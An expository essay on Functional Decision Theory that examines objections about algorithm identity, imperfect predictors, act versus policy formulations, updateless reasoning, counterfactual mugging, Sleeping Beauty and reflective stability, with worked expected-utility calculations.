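The philosopher MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that no fact settles which processes share the agent's algorithm. His argument runs as follows:

1. FDT tells an agent to take account of a correlation between its act and another event if both come from the same algorithm, and to ignore mere correlations.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
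3. Nothing in the process itself makes one interpretation the right one.
4. So there is no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, even if she simulates the agent. FDT recommends one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

MacAskill supports the premises about interpretation by imagining a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. The minus sign may mean what it means here, in which case the machine computes the negative of each sum. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two machines do the same thing in different notation. He thinks that either description fits and that no deeper fact determines which is correct.

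The calculator example doesn't show that the problem would also affect any account of when one process depends on another's output, as MacAskill believes it would. An FDT agent's graph has to show what would change if the sum were different, and that doesn't depend on whether the two machines run the "same" algorithm. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, our calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337, whether or not their algorithms count as the same. A scribe who copies down a calculator's display also belongs in the graph, even though she does no arithmetic.

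His other example is harder to answer. Functional decision theory lacks an account of when a physical process performs a computation. Most existing accounts look for a mapping from physical states to states of the computation, and there can be very many such mappings. If the theory adopted one of these accounts, some part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function under one of the mappings. When the agent imagined taking two boxes instead of one, it would then also have to imagine a different economy, and the effects could outweigh the million dollars.

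One could exclude the economy by restricting the mappings, for example to those that somebody can write down without first working out what the agent's function returns. A mapping that fails this test does all the calculating, and the economy contributes nothing. This rule seems reasonable, but FDT's equation doesn't contain it, so the person who draws the graph has to add it.

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski replies that FDT was an umbrella term for several related theories, that its vagueness was partly by design, and that other theories, including EDT, share these problems. This may be a fair defence of FDT against its rivals, but an agent that has to act on FDT's output still needs to know which variables in its model depend on which others.

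### Slightly better predictors

A predictor needs only to do better than chance, and she can do that without simulating anyone. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. In others, she knows how the agent chose in the past, or she has painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. With the payoffs used here, an EDT agent one-boxes once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

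An FDT agent would take both boxes in such cases, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye color. MacAskill concludes that FDT agrees with CDT in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was the motivation for FDT. Demski suggested to him that a defender of FDT could accept this. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

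Suppose the predictor fills box B for every Scot. A Scot who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, and one who takes only box B leaves with $1,000,000. Two-boxing is therefore the better choice if we measure by winnings, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. People who feel drawn to one-boxing may be imagining a predictor who would have foreseen a switch to two-boxing.

MacAskill has a further objection that this defence doesn't answer. It starts with a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, that makes people tend to one-box and also, by a separate route, causes money to be in box B. An FDT agent treats this as a mere correlation and two-boxes. If instead the money is there because someone examines the condition and fills the box when it will make the person one-box, then someone is making a prediction, and FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. But the examiner might understand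 what she is doing fully, partly or hardly at all. There could also be no examiner, and the condition itself could be made gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor. Somewhere along either series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation between two-boxing and one-boxing, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

A change in the recommended act isn't strange in itself. An EDT agent also switches between two-boxing and one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy crosses 50.05%, but the two acts have equal expected value at that point, so the choice makes little difference near it. An FDT graph, as Yudkowsky and Soares draw it, either has an arrow to the prediction or lacks one. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing if the arrow is present and $1,000 lower if it is absent. A trivial physical change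 that removes the arrow therefore shifts the comparison by $980,000.

Dependence would have to come in degrees to avoid this jump. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it does when they write that an imperfect model leaves the interdependence "weakened, but not eliminated", but they don't explain how to measure what remains.

### A good model that is not a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Newcomb's predictor has an accurate mental representation of the function of the agent, Fiona, so that Fiona has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. They don't claim that the predictor computes this function, but in their calculation the predictor behaves like a copy of Fiona that occasionally malfunctions.

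A good model can differ from a copy in other ways. Imagine a predictor who has read that FDT agents one-box. She knows that Fiona follows FDT, so she forecasts "one-box" without going through Fiona's reasoning, and she is always right. We can't tell from her record whether her forecast would have changed if Fiona's function had returned "two-box". It might have stayed the same, because she never looks at the calculation. It might instead have changed, because whoever wrote what she read had worked out the function's output and would have written something else.

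The following calculation, which is not in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, shows what Fiona needs to know. Let α be the probability that box B is full if her function returns "one-box", and β the probability that it is full if her function returns "two-box". One-boxing is worth α × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth β × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing wins when

α − β > 0.001

Fiona can learn about α from her own history, but not about β, because her function never returns "two-box" on these inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares get β = 0.01 by assuming that the predictor would be just as accurate about a two-boxing Fiona. Fiona could look at how the predictor treats people who take both boxes, but those people compute other functions. It helps that the required difference is so small, but she still needs some basis for assuming it.

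Bentham's Bulldog argues that the idea of running the same algorithm leads to a paradox. In his example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to it at every moment until the game, and who then defects. The agent should defect as well. But if it does, the two are running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. If it cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so it should defect. An obvious reply is that an agent that responds to the other player's choice can't be running the same algorithm. He therefore supposes that the agent doesn't know what the other player did, and asks which act it has most objective reason to choose.

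The reasoning is circular because the agent uses its present choice to determine whether the algorithms match. If two prisoners compute the same function on the same inputs, they can't choose differently. So if the other prisoner has defected, either the agent's function also returns "defect" or the two functions are different. An agent can avoid the circularity with a test of sameness that doesn't depend on its choice, such as a comparison of the two programs. Matching past choices aren't enough, since two functions can agree on every input so far and differ on the next.

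### The function or the agent

Identifying the agent's function would matter less if the agent could instead suppose something contingent, as Schwarz proposed: "I am the kind of agent who chooses a here". He also asks why Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain that it follows FDT and remains certain under every supposition. He guesses that they have a reason, but they don't give it.

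The two suppositions can recommend different acts, as Schwarz's Procreation case shows. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that he is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice stays as it was, and he is better off childless. If he supposes that FDT recommends having none, then his father may well have had none either, so he might not exist. He prefers a miserable life to no life, so by this reasoning FDT recommends having children.

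Whether FDT has this result depends on how finely one distinguishes inputs. The variable in FDT's equation is specific to one agent's beliefs, graph and observations. The father had different beliefs and observations, so his choice was the same rule's output on different inputs, and therefore a different variable. An arrow from the son's variable to the father's would need justification. Schwarz's supposition is about what FDT recommends in a type of problem, so it covers both men.

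Requiring identical inputs would block the case, but then hardly any two agents would share a variable. Even twins who ate different breakfasts have different inputs. FDT can recommend that they cooperate only if someone decides which differences to ignore.

A defender of FDT could explain the assumption that the agent is certain it follows FDT by noting that the agent cares what FDT returns because it expects its body to carry out the result. The less sure the agent is that it follows FDT, the less it can infer about its own act by supposing that FDT returns a particular output. Schwarz's alternative doesn't need this assumption because it concerns the agent's act directly. But on his view, as on Kocurek's contingent reading of FDT, two agents with no shared history have no reason to cooperate.

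### When the agent doesn't know which procedure it runs

The smoking lesion problem shows what FDT does when an agent is unsure about its own procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

In a model of this story, the agent has one of two possible sets of preferences. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. An FDT agent's beliefs P include her utilities, so there are two versions of P, called P_S and P_R, and therefore two decision functions. FDT(P_S, G) controls her act if she has the lesion, and FDT(P_R, G) controls it if she doesn't. She can't tell by introspection which of them she is running.

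Suppose that Fiona is in fact running FDT(P_S, G). Let p be her probability for having the lesion, and q her probability that the other function returns "smoke". She intervenes on the output of FDT(P_S, G) and gets these expected utilities:

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of survival, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. No arrow leads from the function to the lesion, so p is the same in both lines, and smoking is better by p × $1,000, which is the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that this function is in control. If one person in five has the lesion, the advantage is $200. Fiona smokes whenever p is greater than zero.

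Her uncertainty reduces what is at stake but doesn't change the recommendation, because the output of FDT(P_S, G) affects nothing in the cases where it doesn't control her act. In Newcomb's problem, uncertainty can change the recommendation. Suppose Fiona's function controls her act, but she suspects that the predictor has modelled some other function. Two-boxing gains her $1,000 if she is right, and one-boxing gains her nearly a million if she is wrong, so the recommendation depends on how likely she thinks each possibility is.

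To carry out the intervention in the lesion model, Fiona's program has to name the variable FDT(P_S, G), and that name contains her preferences. Oddly, the model also requires her not to conclude from the name that she enjoys smoking and therefore has the lesion. If she did, p would be 1, and she could learn nothing more about her health from her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is contrived to have agents choose in ignorance of their own desires. They also think the problem is unfair to EDT. If Eve lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. The problem also does not fully answer Schwarz's question, because both procedures Fiona might be running are FDT, so she is unsure what she wants but not which decision theory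 she follows.

### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a version called *pragmatic FDT*, partly in reply to MacAskill. In this version, two processes count as equivalent if someone can construct a suitable mapping between them, and there is no absolute definition of when two algorithms are the same.

Let f be the agent's decision function, and g the function that some other process computes. A mapping φ pairs the inputs of f with inputs of g, and the outputs of f with outputs of g, in a way that one can reverse. The functions match under φ if

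g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that the mapping covers. In other words, translating the input and running g gives the same result as running f and translating the output. The mapping can group inputs together, so that every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input. It can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, and that may be all the agent needs.

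The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends, and the expected utility of that act. This is its baseline.
2. It searches for mappings, likely to be correct, between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. It evaluates each mapping by finding the rule from inputs to outputs that would be best if choosing the rule also set the matching process. It weights the result by the probability that the mapping is correct. With the remaining probability, the world behaves as in the baseline.
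4. If the best rule under some mapping beats the baseline, the mapping is *exploitable*, and the agent adopts the best such rule it has found. If no mapping is exploitable, it defaults to the act that CDT recommends.

The two calculators match under a mapping that adds or removes the minus sign, so nobody needs to know what the foreign manufacturer meant by the sign. An agent can exploit a mapping only if it understands how its choice of rule would change the matching process and so affect its own utility. The US economy doesn't count as the agent's own computation, because nobody has proposed a mapping of that kind between it and a brain. A gene that predicts two-boxing doesn't count either, unless somebody sees the gene change with the decision.

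An agent could look for mappings by comparing two programs, feeding both processes many inputs while trying to make them diverge, or checking a predictor's record with randomized trials. These tests can show that two processes agree over a range of inputs, but not what the other process would do if the agent's function returned something else on the same input. MacDermott and colleagues said no experimenter can run that trial. Pragmatic FDT's third step instead assumes that choosing a rule sets the matching process. Few critics of CDT would object to this assumption for an exact simulation, but it treats a match as a dependence without further evidence.

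The proposal's author isn't troubled by MacAskill's objection about sophistication and expects the recommendation to change more than once. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd person with good instincts. It takes one box against a predictor who simulates it accurately. An agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation takes one box there and both boxes in reality. On this view, each change in the recommendation occurs where an exploitable mapping appears or changes.

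### What the default does

The proposal contains no worked numbers, so the arithmetic below is an addition. Let w be the agent's probability that the mapping between its decision and the predictor's forecast is correct, and suppose that the forecast always matches the choice when the mapping is correct. Let b be the agent's probability, in the baseline, that box B is full.

| Option | If the mapping is correct | If it isn't | Expected utility |
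|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | b × $1,000,000 | (w + (1 − w)b) × $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | (1 − w)b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Two-box, as CDT values it | Not considered | b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | b × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

One-boxing has a higher value than CDT assigns to two-boxing when w(1 − b) is greater than 0.001. If the agent values both acts with the same weights, b cancels out and one-boxing has the higher value when w is greater than 0.001.

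The four published steps support the comparison with CDT's valuation. The agent first calculates the baseline's expected utility, and a mapping is exploitable if its best rule has a higher expected utility. No step requires the agent to recalculate the value of two-boxing in light of the mapping.

This makes the agent's choice depend on b. If b is 0.5, the agent one-boxes when w is above 0.002. If b is 0.99, w has to be above 0.1. If b is 0.999 or more, the agent never one-boxes, even when it is certain that the mapping is correct.

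A successful one-boxer should have a high b. Suppose the agent is certain of the mapping and expects to one-box, and is therefore certain that box B is full. CDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000, while one-boxing brings only $1,000,000, so the agent defaults to two-boxing. Once it notices this, it expects box B to be empty, the baseline falls to $1,000, and one-boxing looks better again. The agent keeps switching between the two acts, like a CDT agent in Death in Damascus. Fiona escapes this loop because whenever she imagines two-boxing, she imagines that box B is probably empty. The pragmatic agent can escape it in the same way, by valuing both acts with the same weights.

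After that repair, the default is no longer needed in this problem, because two-boxing wins by $1,000 when w is 0 without an appeal to CDT. In the published version, a rule determines whether the agent acts on a mapping or on CDT's recommendation. That version's top-level procedure, as defined in the first section, is therefore the whole four-step rule, and CDT is one of its tools.

The repaired comparison also softens the jump that MacAskill objected to. The advantage of one-boxing is w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which rises steadily with w and is zero at w = 0.001. If w grows gradually as predictors become more sophisticated, the recommendation changes at the point where the two acts are equally good. However, w measures the agent's uncertainty, and an agent in MacAskill's series might know every physical detail of the predictor. Without uncertainty to smooth the change, the agent would need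 a measure of how closely two processes match.

Such a low threshold also makes the advice about the shrewd person hard to defend. If she is likely to foresee two-boxing, b is close to 0, and both comparisons favour one-boxing once w passes 0.001. The agent would take both boxes only if it thought there was less than one chance in a thousand that her forecast would follow its choice, yet the proposal grants a real connection between the two.

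An agent can use a mapping only if it finds one, so two agents with the same evidence about the same predictor may choose differently because one is better at searching. The proposal's author considers this legitimate, but the choice remains underspecified until someone decides how the search works and how likely a mapping must be before the agent considers it. The agent also ends the search by adopting a rule that covers several observations, such as "One-box if simulated, two-box if real", whereas FDT's equation picks a single act for the observation the agent has made.

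## Choosing an act or a policy, and from which beliefs

In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the version of FDT they prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act and then looks up what the policy prescribes for what it has seen. They give no equation for this version. Written out to match their description, it sits beside the published equation like this:

Acts: FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

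Policies: π* = argmax over π in Π of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π)), after which the agent does π*(x)

Π is the set of all policies. The variable's name no longer includes the observation x because the agent now sets its function's responses to every observation at once. This makes the search longer, since two acts and ten possible observations give 1,024 policies to compare. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the difference between the two versions matters only in problems with several agents.

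### Answers that have to match

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the difference does matter. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and lets the agent ask for either $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that chooses acts has one variable for its answer to heads and another for its answer to tails, with no arrow between them. Let p be its probability that it would ask for $20 on tails. Asking for $20 on heads is then worth $20 × p, and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − p), so it asks for $20 only if p is above one third. An agent that expects to ask for $10 on tails will therefore ask for $10 on heads. It reasons the same way about tails, so its expectations are correct. An agent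 that chooses policies compares all four and picks "$20 either way".

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, found this fault in his own first version and fixed it by making the agent choose a policy. Some defenders of the first version thought the fix unnecessary, because an agent with the right beliefs about how its two answers are related would already choose well. Take a game in which two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and each gets $10 only if they say different letters. If each copy believes that the other will say B when it says A, and the first copy says A, both get the $10. But someone has to solve the game first to give the copies those beliefs. The policy version calculates the answer, which is to say A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2.

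It also finds that the reverse policy is equally good, so the copies need a tie-breaking rule that does not depend on the number each has seen. If each copy broke the tie in favour of the policy that lets it say A, both would say A and get nothing.

### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* uses a similar gap to argue that FDT lacks *self-endorsement*, the property of a decision theory that an agent following it would not choose to replace it. An experimenter clones a deterministic agent and has it play a prisoner's dilemma against its clone. One of them, picked at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. The guard's payoffs are one point higher than the inmate's would be in the same position:

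| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

An act-choosing FDT agent in the guard's role intervenes on its function's output for "guard". The inmate acts on the output for "inmate", which is a different variable. If the inmate cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) to the guard and defecting is worth 6p, so defecting is better by 4 − 2p. Defecting is better for the inmate by the same margin, given the guard's probability of cooperating. Both therefore defect and get 0 and −1, whereas a pair that always cooperated in such games would get 4 and 3. An agent that expected to play this game would want to replace FDT with the rule "cooperate in either role". Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for recommending its own replacement, and the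 same criticism applies to their equation.

According to the post, changing the guard's output has no effect on the inmate, even if both outputs depend on some common computation because they come from the same program. "Do" cuts every arrow into the variable it sets, so the change doesn't affect the common computation either. One output also can't depend directly on the other, since a function can consistently treat guards and inmates differently.

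A commenter then pointed out the footnotes about policies. The post's author agreed that the agent could intervene on a single variable for its policy, upstream of all its individual outputs, and that this seems to solve the problem. The objection now applies only to the equation that Yudkowsky and Soares printed.

Both the charge and the repair depend on whose payoff V measures, which the exchange doesn't specify. The guard's calculation above counts only the guard's payoff, so it already uses the agent's knowledge of its role. A policy-choosing guard that also counted only the guard's payoff would pick "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which is worth 6 to a guard. The inmate, counting only the inmate's payoff, would pick "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate". Each would then follow the part of its policy that applies to its own role, and both would defect.

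Choosing a policy helps only if the twins evaluate it using their beliefs from before they learned their roles, when each had an even chance of being the guard. "Always cooperate" is then worth 3.5, "always defect" is worth −0.5, and each mixed policy is worth 0.5. But with those beliefs, the act version also cooperates. Setting the output for "guard" to "cooperate" loses the agent 2 or 4 points if it turns out to be the guard. If it turns out to be the inmate, its twin is the guard, and the twin's cooperation gains the agent 6 or 8 points. On average, cooperating is better by 1 + 2p.

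The published equation doesn't condition on the observation, so this was arguably always the right way to apply it, although according to the post the paper is unclear on the point. The coin game is therefore the better argument for choosing policies, because the result in the guard's game depends on which beliefs the agent judges from.

### Players who run different procedures

A policy coordinates copies of one agent. It does less for agents that compute different functions, because each can set only its own policy. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. If he then steals something small, CDT recommends letting it go, since revenge would only add to her losses. But if Bob rarely steals from people who take revenge, a policy of revenge protects Alice's property, and she seldom has to carry it out.

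This game has two equilibria, or combinations of policies in which neither player would gain by changing alone. In one, Alice would take revenge for a theft and Bob doesn't steal, while in the other she wouldn't and he does. Suppose Bob chooses a policy too. Alice's graph has an arrow from her policy to his, because she thinks he will foresee her revenge and leave her alone. Bob's graph has an arrow from his policy to hers, because she will, he thinks, foresee that threats won't deter him and give them up. If both act on these graphs, he steals and she takes revenge, which is the worst result for both. FDT's equation handles each graph correctly, but it doesn't determine which player is right.

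Choosing policies makes more equilibria reachable, but it doesn't determine which one the agents reach. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a discussion thread, an AI researcher who works on learning agents calls games between several agents an open problem. The researcher claims that when agents of a certain design play the same game repeatedly, they converge on results that are nearly *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody could do much better without somebody else doing worse, and that each player gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself. The researcher had not written out a full proof. Even if the claim is true, which efficient result the players reach depends on their prior beliefs. For example, an agent does well to bargain hard if it expects the others to give in, but not if it expects them to bargain hard too.

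The thread's example is a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which two players cooperate and the third defects. The result is efficient, and the two cooperators still do better than they could have guaranteed on their own, so neither condition rules it out. The defector does best, so an agent entering this game might want the others to believe it is a CDT agent. The researcher replies that being a defector isn't always an advantage, because other priors lead to other results. But FDT doesn't specify the priors, so the outcome again depends on something outside the theory.

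### The blackmail letter

An agent needs beliefs from which to judge its policy even when it faces a single opponent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *mechanical blackmail* problem, an agent receives a letter from a program that a blackmailer has written and started. The program will publish information that would cost both the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000, and only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

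CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers how its response affects whether it gets a letter. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If the agent's function returns "pay", the blackmailer targets it every time and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the agent's expected loss is e × $1,000,000. So the agent refuses whenever e is below 0.1%.

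Yudkowsky and Soares work through an example with an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They add that the agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

The threshold is the demand divided by the damage, so it can be much higher than in this example. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher releases a computer virus that will cost a stock-trading agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. They assume a perfect predictor. With an imperfect one, under the same formula, the agent should refuse unless the researcher would wrongly target more than two thirds of refusers.

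An agent that has received the letter and is about to refuse can work out that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. It refuses anyway, because it weights this outcome by how likely it was before the letter came.

That makes the earlier beliefs very important. One participant in the discussion thread claims to be able to exploit FDT agents by blackmailing them whether or not they pay, for the satisfaction of making them look foolish. Defenders answer that an FDT agent would ignore someone who had adopted this aim as a bargaining tactic, but would pay someone who really had it. The agent must then judge which kind of blackmailer it faces, and the blackmail letter is evidence about that.

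Suppose that before any letter arrives, the agent is 99.95% sure that the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers only 0.01% of the time, and gives a 0.05% chance that she blackmails everybody. Its overall value for e is about 0.06%, so refusing costs about $600 and the agent refuses. But if the agent knows it refuses, the letter's arrival raises the probability that she blackmails everybody to about 83%. The agent would pay if it recalculated with this new probability, but the published equation uses the original one.

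### A coin that has already landed

MacDermott and colleagues treat the choice of beliefs as separate from the choice of hypothetical. Evidential, causal and functional theories can each be *updateless*, using the agent's beliefs from before its present observations, or *updateful*, using beliefs that include those observations, so there are six theories in all. The updateless forms of EDT and FDT nearly always agree, but their updateful forms disagree about the termite letter.

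The *counterfactual mugging* problem isolates the choice. Omega, a predictor that everyone trusts, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, the output "pay" has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and "refuse" has an expected value of zero. The FDT agent pays because it keeps the possibility of heads in its calculation and its output on tails affects Omega's prediction. The act and policy versions agree here.

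LessWrong describes what other agents would do if they could commit themselves at different times. Omega is supposed to make its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation.

| When the agent can commit itself | CDT | EDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the scan, before it learns how the coin landed | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After it learns that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

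A CDT agent commits itself before the scan because its commitment will then affect the simulation. An EDT agent needs only to believe that its choice and the simulation's are correlated, an assumption usually included in the problem. Both results change if the agent suspects that it may be the simulation, because it can then have a reason to pay even after seeing tails.

According to the researcher in the discussion thread, almost any reasonable learning algorithm that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem ends up taking one box, but such algorithms don't learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. A learner that credits each payoff to its most recent act will find that paying costs it $100 every time. An updateless agent has to start out updateless or be able to reason its way to a commitment before the coin lands.

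### The sandwich

MacAskill objects that judging by a prior is a poor way to choose. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that you should clearly order hummus, even though avocado is the better order according to your prior.

Demski replies that one should use the prior to judge policies, and that "order avocado" is not the best policy. If you had given avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, always ordering it would get you your favourite 70% of the time, while ordering whichever one you turn out to prefer would get you your favourite every time. So an agent that judges policies by the prior orders hummus once it has tasted both and found that it prefers hummus. Its policy makes its order depend on what it has learned, much as the agent at the window takes an umbrella when it sees rain.

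This answers the objection as MacAskill states it, but assumes that the prior allowed for what the agent later learned. If you had been certain that you would prefer avocado, then "tasted both and preferred hummus" had probability zero. What a policy prescribes for an observation with probability zero doesn't affect the policy's expected utility, so hummus and avocado are tied. An agent that updates also has a problem, because it can't condition on an event with probability zero. But it can at least adopt new beliefs and choose from those, whereas an updateless agent keeps judging from the old ones.

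The two ways of judging agree in the sandwich case, so the reply also doesn't show that the prior is the right standard where they disagree, as in counterfactual mugging.

### Counting the same copies twice

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows a further reason for an FDT agent not to update. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that pays her $1 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads.

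When she wakes, Beauty may reason that tails produces twice as many wakings as heads, so tails has a probability of two thirds. This way of updating on one's own existence is called the self-indication assumption. She may also reason, as an FDT agent would, that her decision now is her decision at every waking, so accepting the bet wins her $2 in total if the coin landed tails. If she reasons in both ways, she values the bet at ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3, or about $0.33, and accepts it. She would accept any stake up to $4, as though the odds on tails were 4:1.

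On Sunday, though, she would have valued the same policy at ½ × $2 − ½ × $3, or −$0.50, and would have committed to refusing. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her beliefs and again in the consequences of her choice.

Leaving out either count restores the 2:1 odds she would have approved on Sunday. A CDT agent can update on being awake because it thinks it controls only the present bet. FDT is built on treating the copies' choices as linked, so an FDT agent has to give up the update instead. The published equation leaves out the update on observations, since it never conditions on x. But an agent that builds its beliefs P by reasoning about why it exists could reintroduce the extra count before applying the equation.

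The 2026 attempt to make FDT operational, which compares four "do" operators, accepts that FDT can't be combined with this kind of update. Its author regrets this, because forgoing the update has strange consequences of its own, and considers the problem a point in favour of CDT.

### Muggings by arithmetic

Omega can use a mathematical fact in place of a coin. Suppose it picks a distant decimal digit of π that the agent doesn't know. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even. Before the calculation, the agent would have given each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying would have had an expected value of $4,950. Afterwards, the agent knows that the digit is even and could never have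 been odd.

In the 2026 operational form, an FDT agent refuses to pay. It forgets facts that depend on its output, such as the hitchhiker's arrival in the city, but remembers the digits of π, which don't. It also disregards its empirical observations, to avoid counting copies twice, but it still knows the digit because it learned it by reasoning. It will pay only with a separate commitment to judge its options as though it had not yet done the calculation. According to the proposal, EDT and CDT would need the same addition.

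Such an agent must distinguish what it works out for itself from what it reads off a calculator, since reading a display is an empirical observation. Under this rule, it should refuse to pay if it computes the digit in its head, but disregard the digit and pay if it reads it off a screen. The proposal's author calls the boundary arbitrary and doesn't know whether a better one exists.

Ignoring all logical knowledge would remove the boundary, but the agent then couldn't calculate an expected utility. It has to forget the digit of π while remembering how to multiply. It also has to know that Omega's prediction resembles its own reasoning, a logical fact it may have discovered only after much thought. The agent must therefore judge from a state late enough to see the connection between its choice and Omega's but early enough that it doesn't yet know the digit, and FDT's equation doesn't specify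 which state that is.

### How far back to go

Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning problems whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do. They offer no general proof, but support the claim with cases like the blackmail letter. An FDT agent that has received the letter could consider switching to CDT for the moment and paying. In the hypothetical where it switches, it is the sort of agent that blackmailers target, so it prefers not to switch.

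The coin game is a counterexample when the published equation is used. Its payoffs depend only on what the agent answers and what it would have answered. Yet an agent that expects to settle for $10 would want to switch from the act version to the policy version and get $20.

The policy version is stable almost by construction. Suppose the payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, and the agent judges any proposed replacement by its existing P and G. The agent's current policy already scores highest by P and G, so no replacement can produce one that scores higher. But this argument holds for any P, and therefore for a P from any date.

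In one example, Omega runs two counterfactual muggings, one with a coin tossed on Monday and one with a coin tossed on Wednesday. Both coins land tails, and Omega comes to collect on Thursday. An agent that judges by its beliefs from Sunday pays twice. An agent that judges by its beliefs from Tuesday pays only for Wednesday's coin, because by Tuesday it already knew how Monday's had landed. Being an agent that pays for Monday's coin is worth $4,950 in expectation by Sunday's beliefs, but is a certain loss of $100 by Tuesday's. So each agent endorses its own starting point and would decline to switch to the other's, even though they disagree about whether to pay for Monday's coin.

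If an agent that updates on everything could rewrite itself on Tuesday, it would turn into the second agent. It would become updateless about coins that had not yet landed but would still update on those that had. CDT agents do something similar when they commit to one-boxing in future Newcomb problems but still two-box in the one they are already in.

FDT can't determine its own starting point. To compare two dates, the agent needs expected utilities, and to calculate those it needs a P that already has a date. If each agent uses its equation to pick a date, the first will pick Sunday and the second will pick Tuesday. If a separate rule picked the date, that rule would be tuning FDT, and FDT would no longer be the agent's top-level procedure.

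FDT can still be the machine's top-level decision process if a programmer settles the matter before the machine runs. But the day she switches it on can affect what it does, because the beliefs she loads into it will include whatever she has learned by then. If she has read in the newspaper that Monday's coin landed tails and adds this to P, the machine will refuse to pay on that toss. If she leaves it out and the machine reads the same newspaper an hour later, it will pay.

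## Whether running the procedure requires further decisions

A programmer who loads a machine's starting beliefs spares it one decision, but the machine seems to face others before it can run FDT. It needs a list of acts to compare, a model to compare them in, and a time to stop. If all its choices come from FDT, it apparently has to run FDT on these matters first:

1. All of an agent's choices come from its top-level procedure.
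2. Running the procedure on any choice involves further choices, such as which acts to list, which model to use and when to stop.
3. The agent has to make those further choices first, by running the procedure on them.
4. So before it can make any choice, the agent has to complete an endless series of others, and it never acts.

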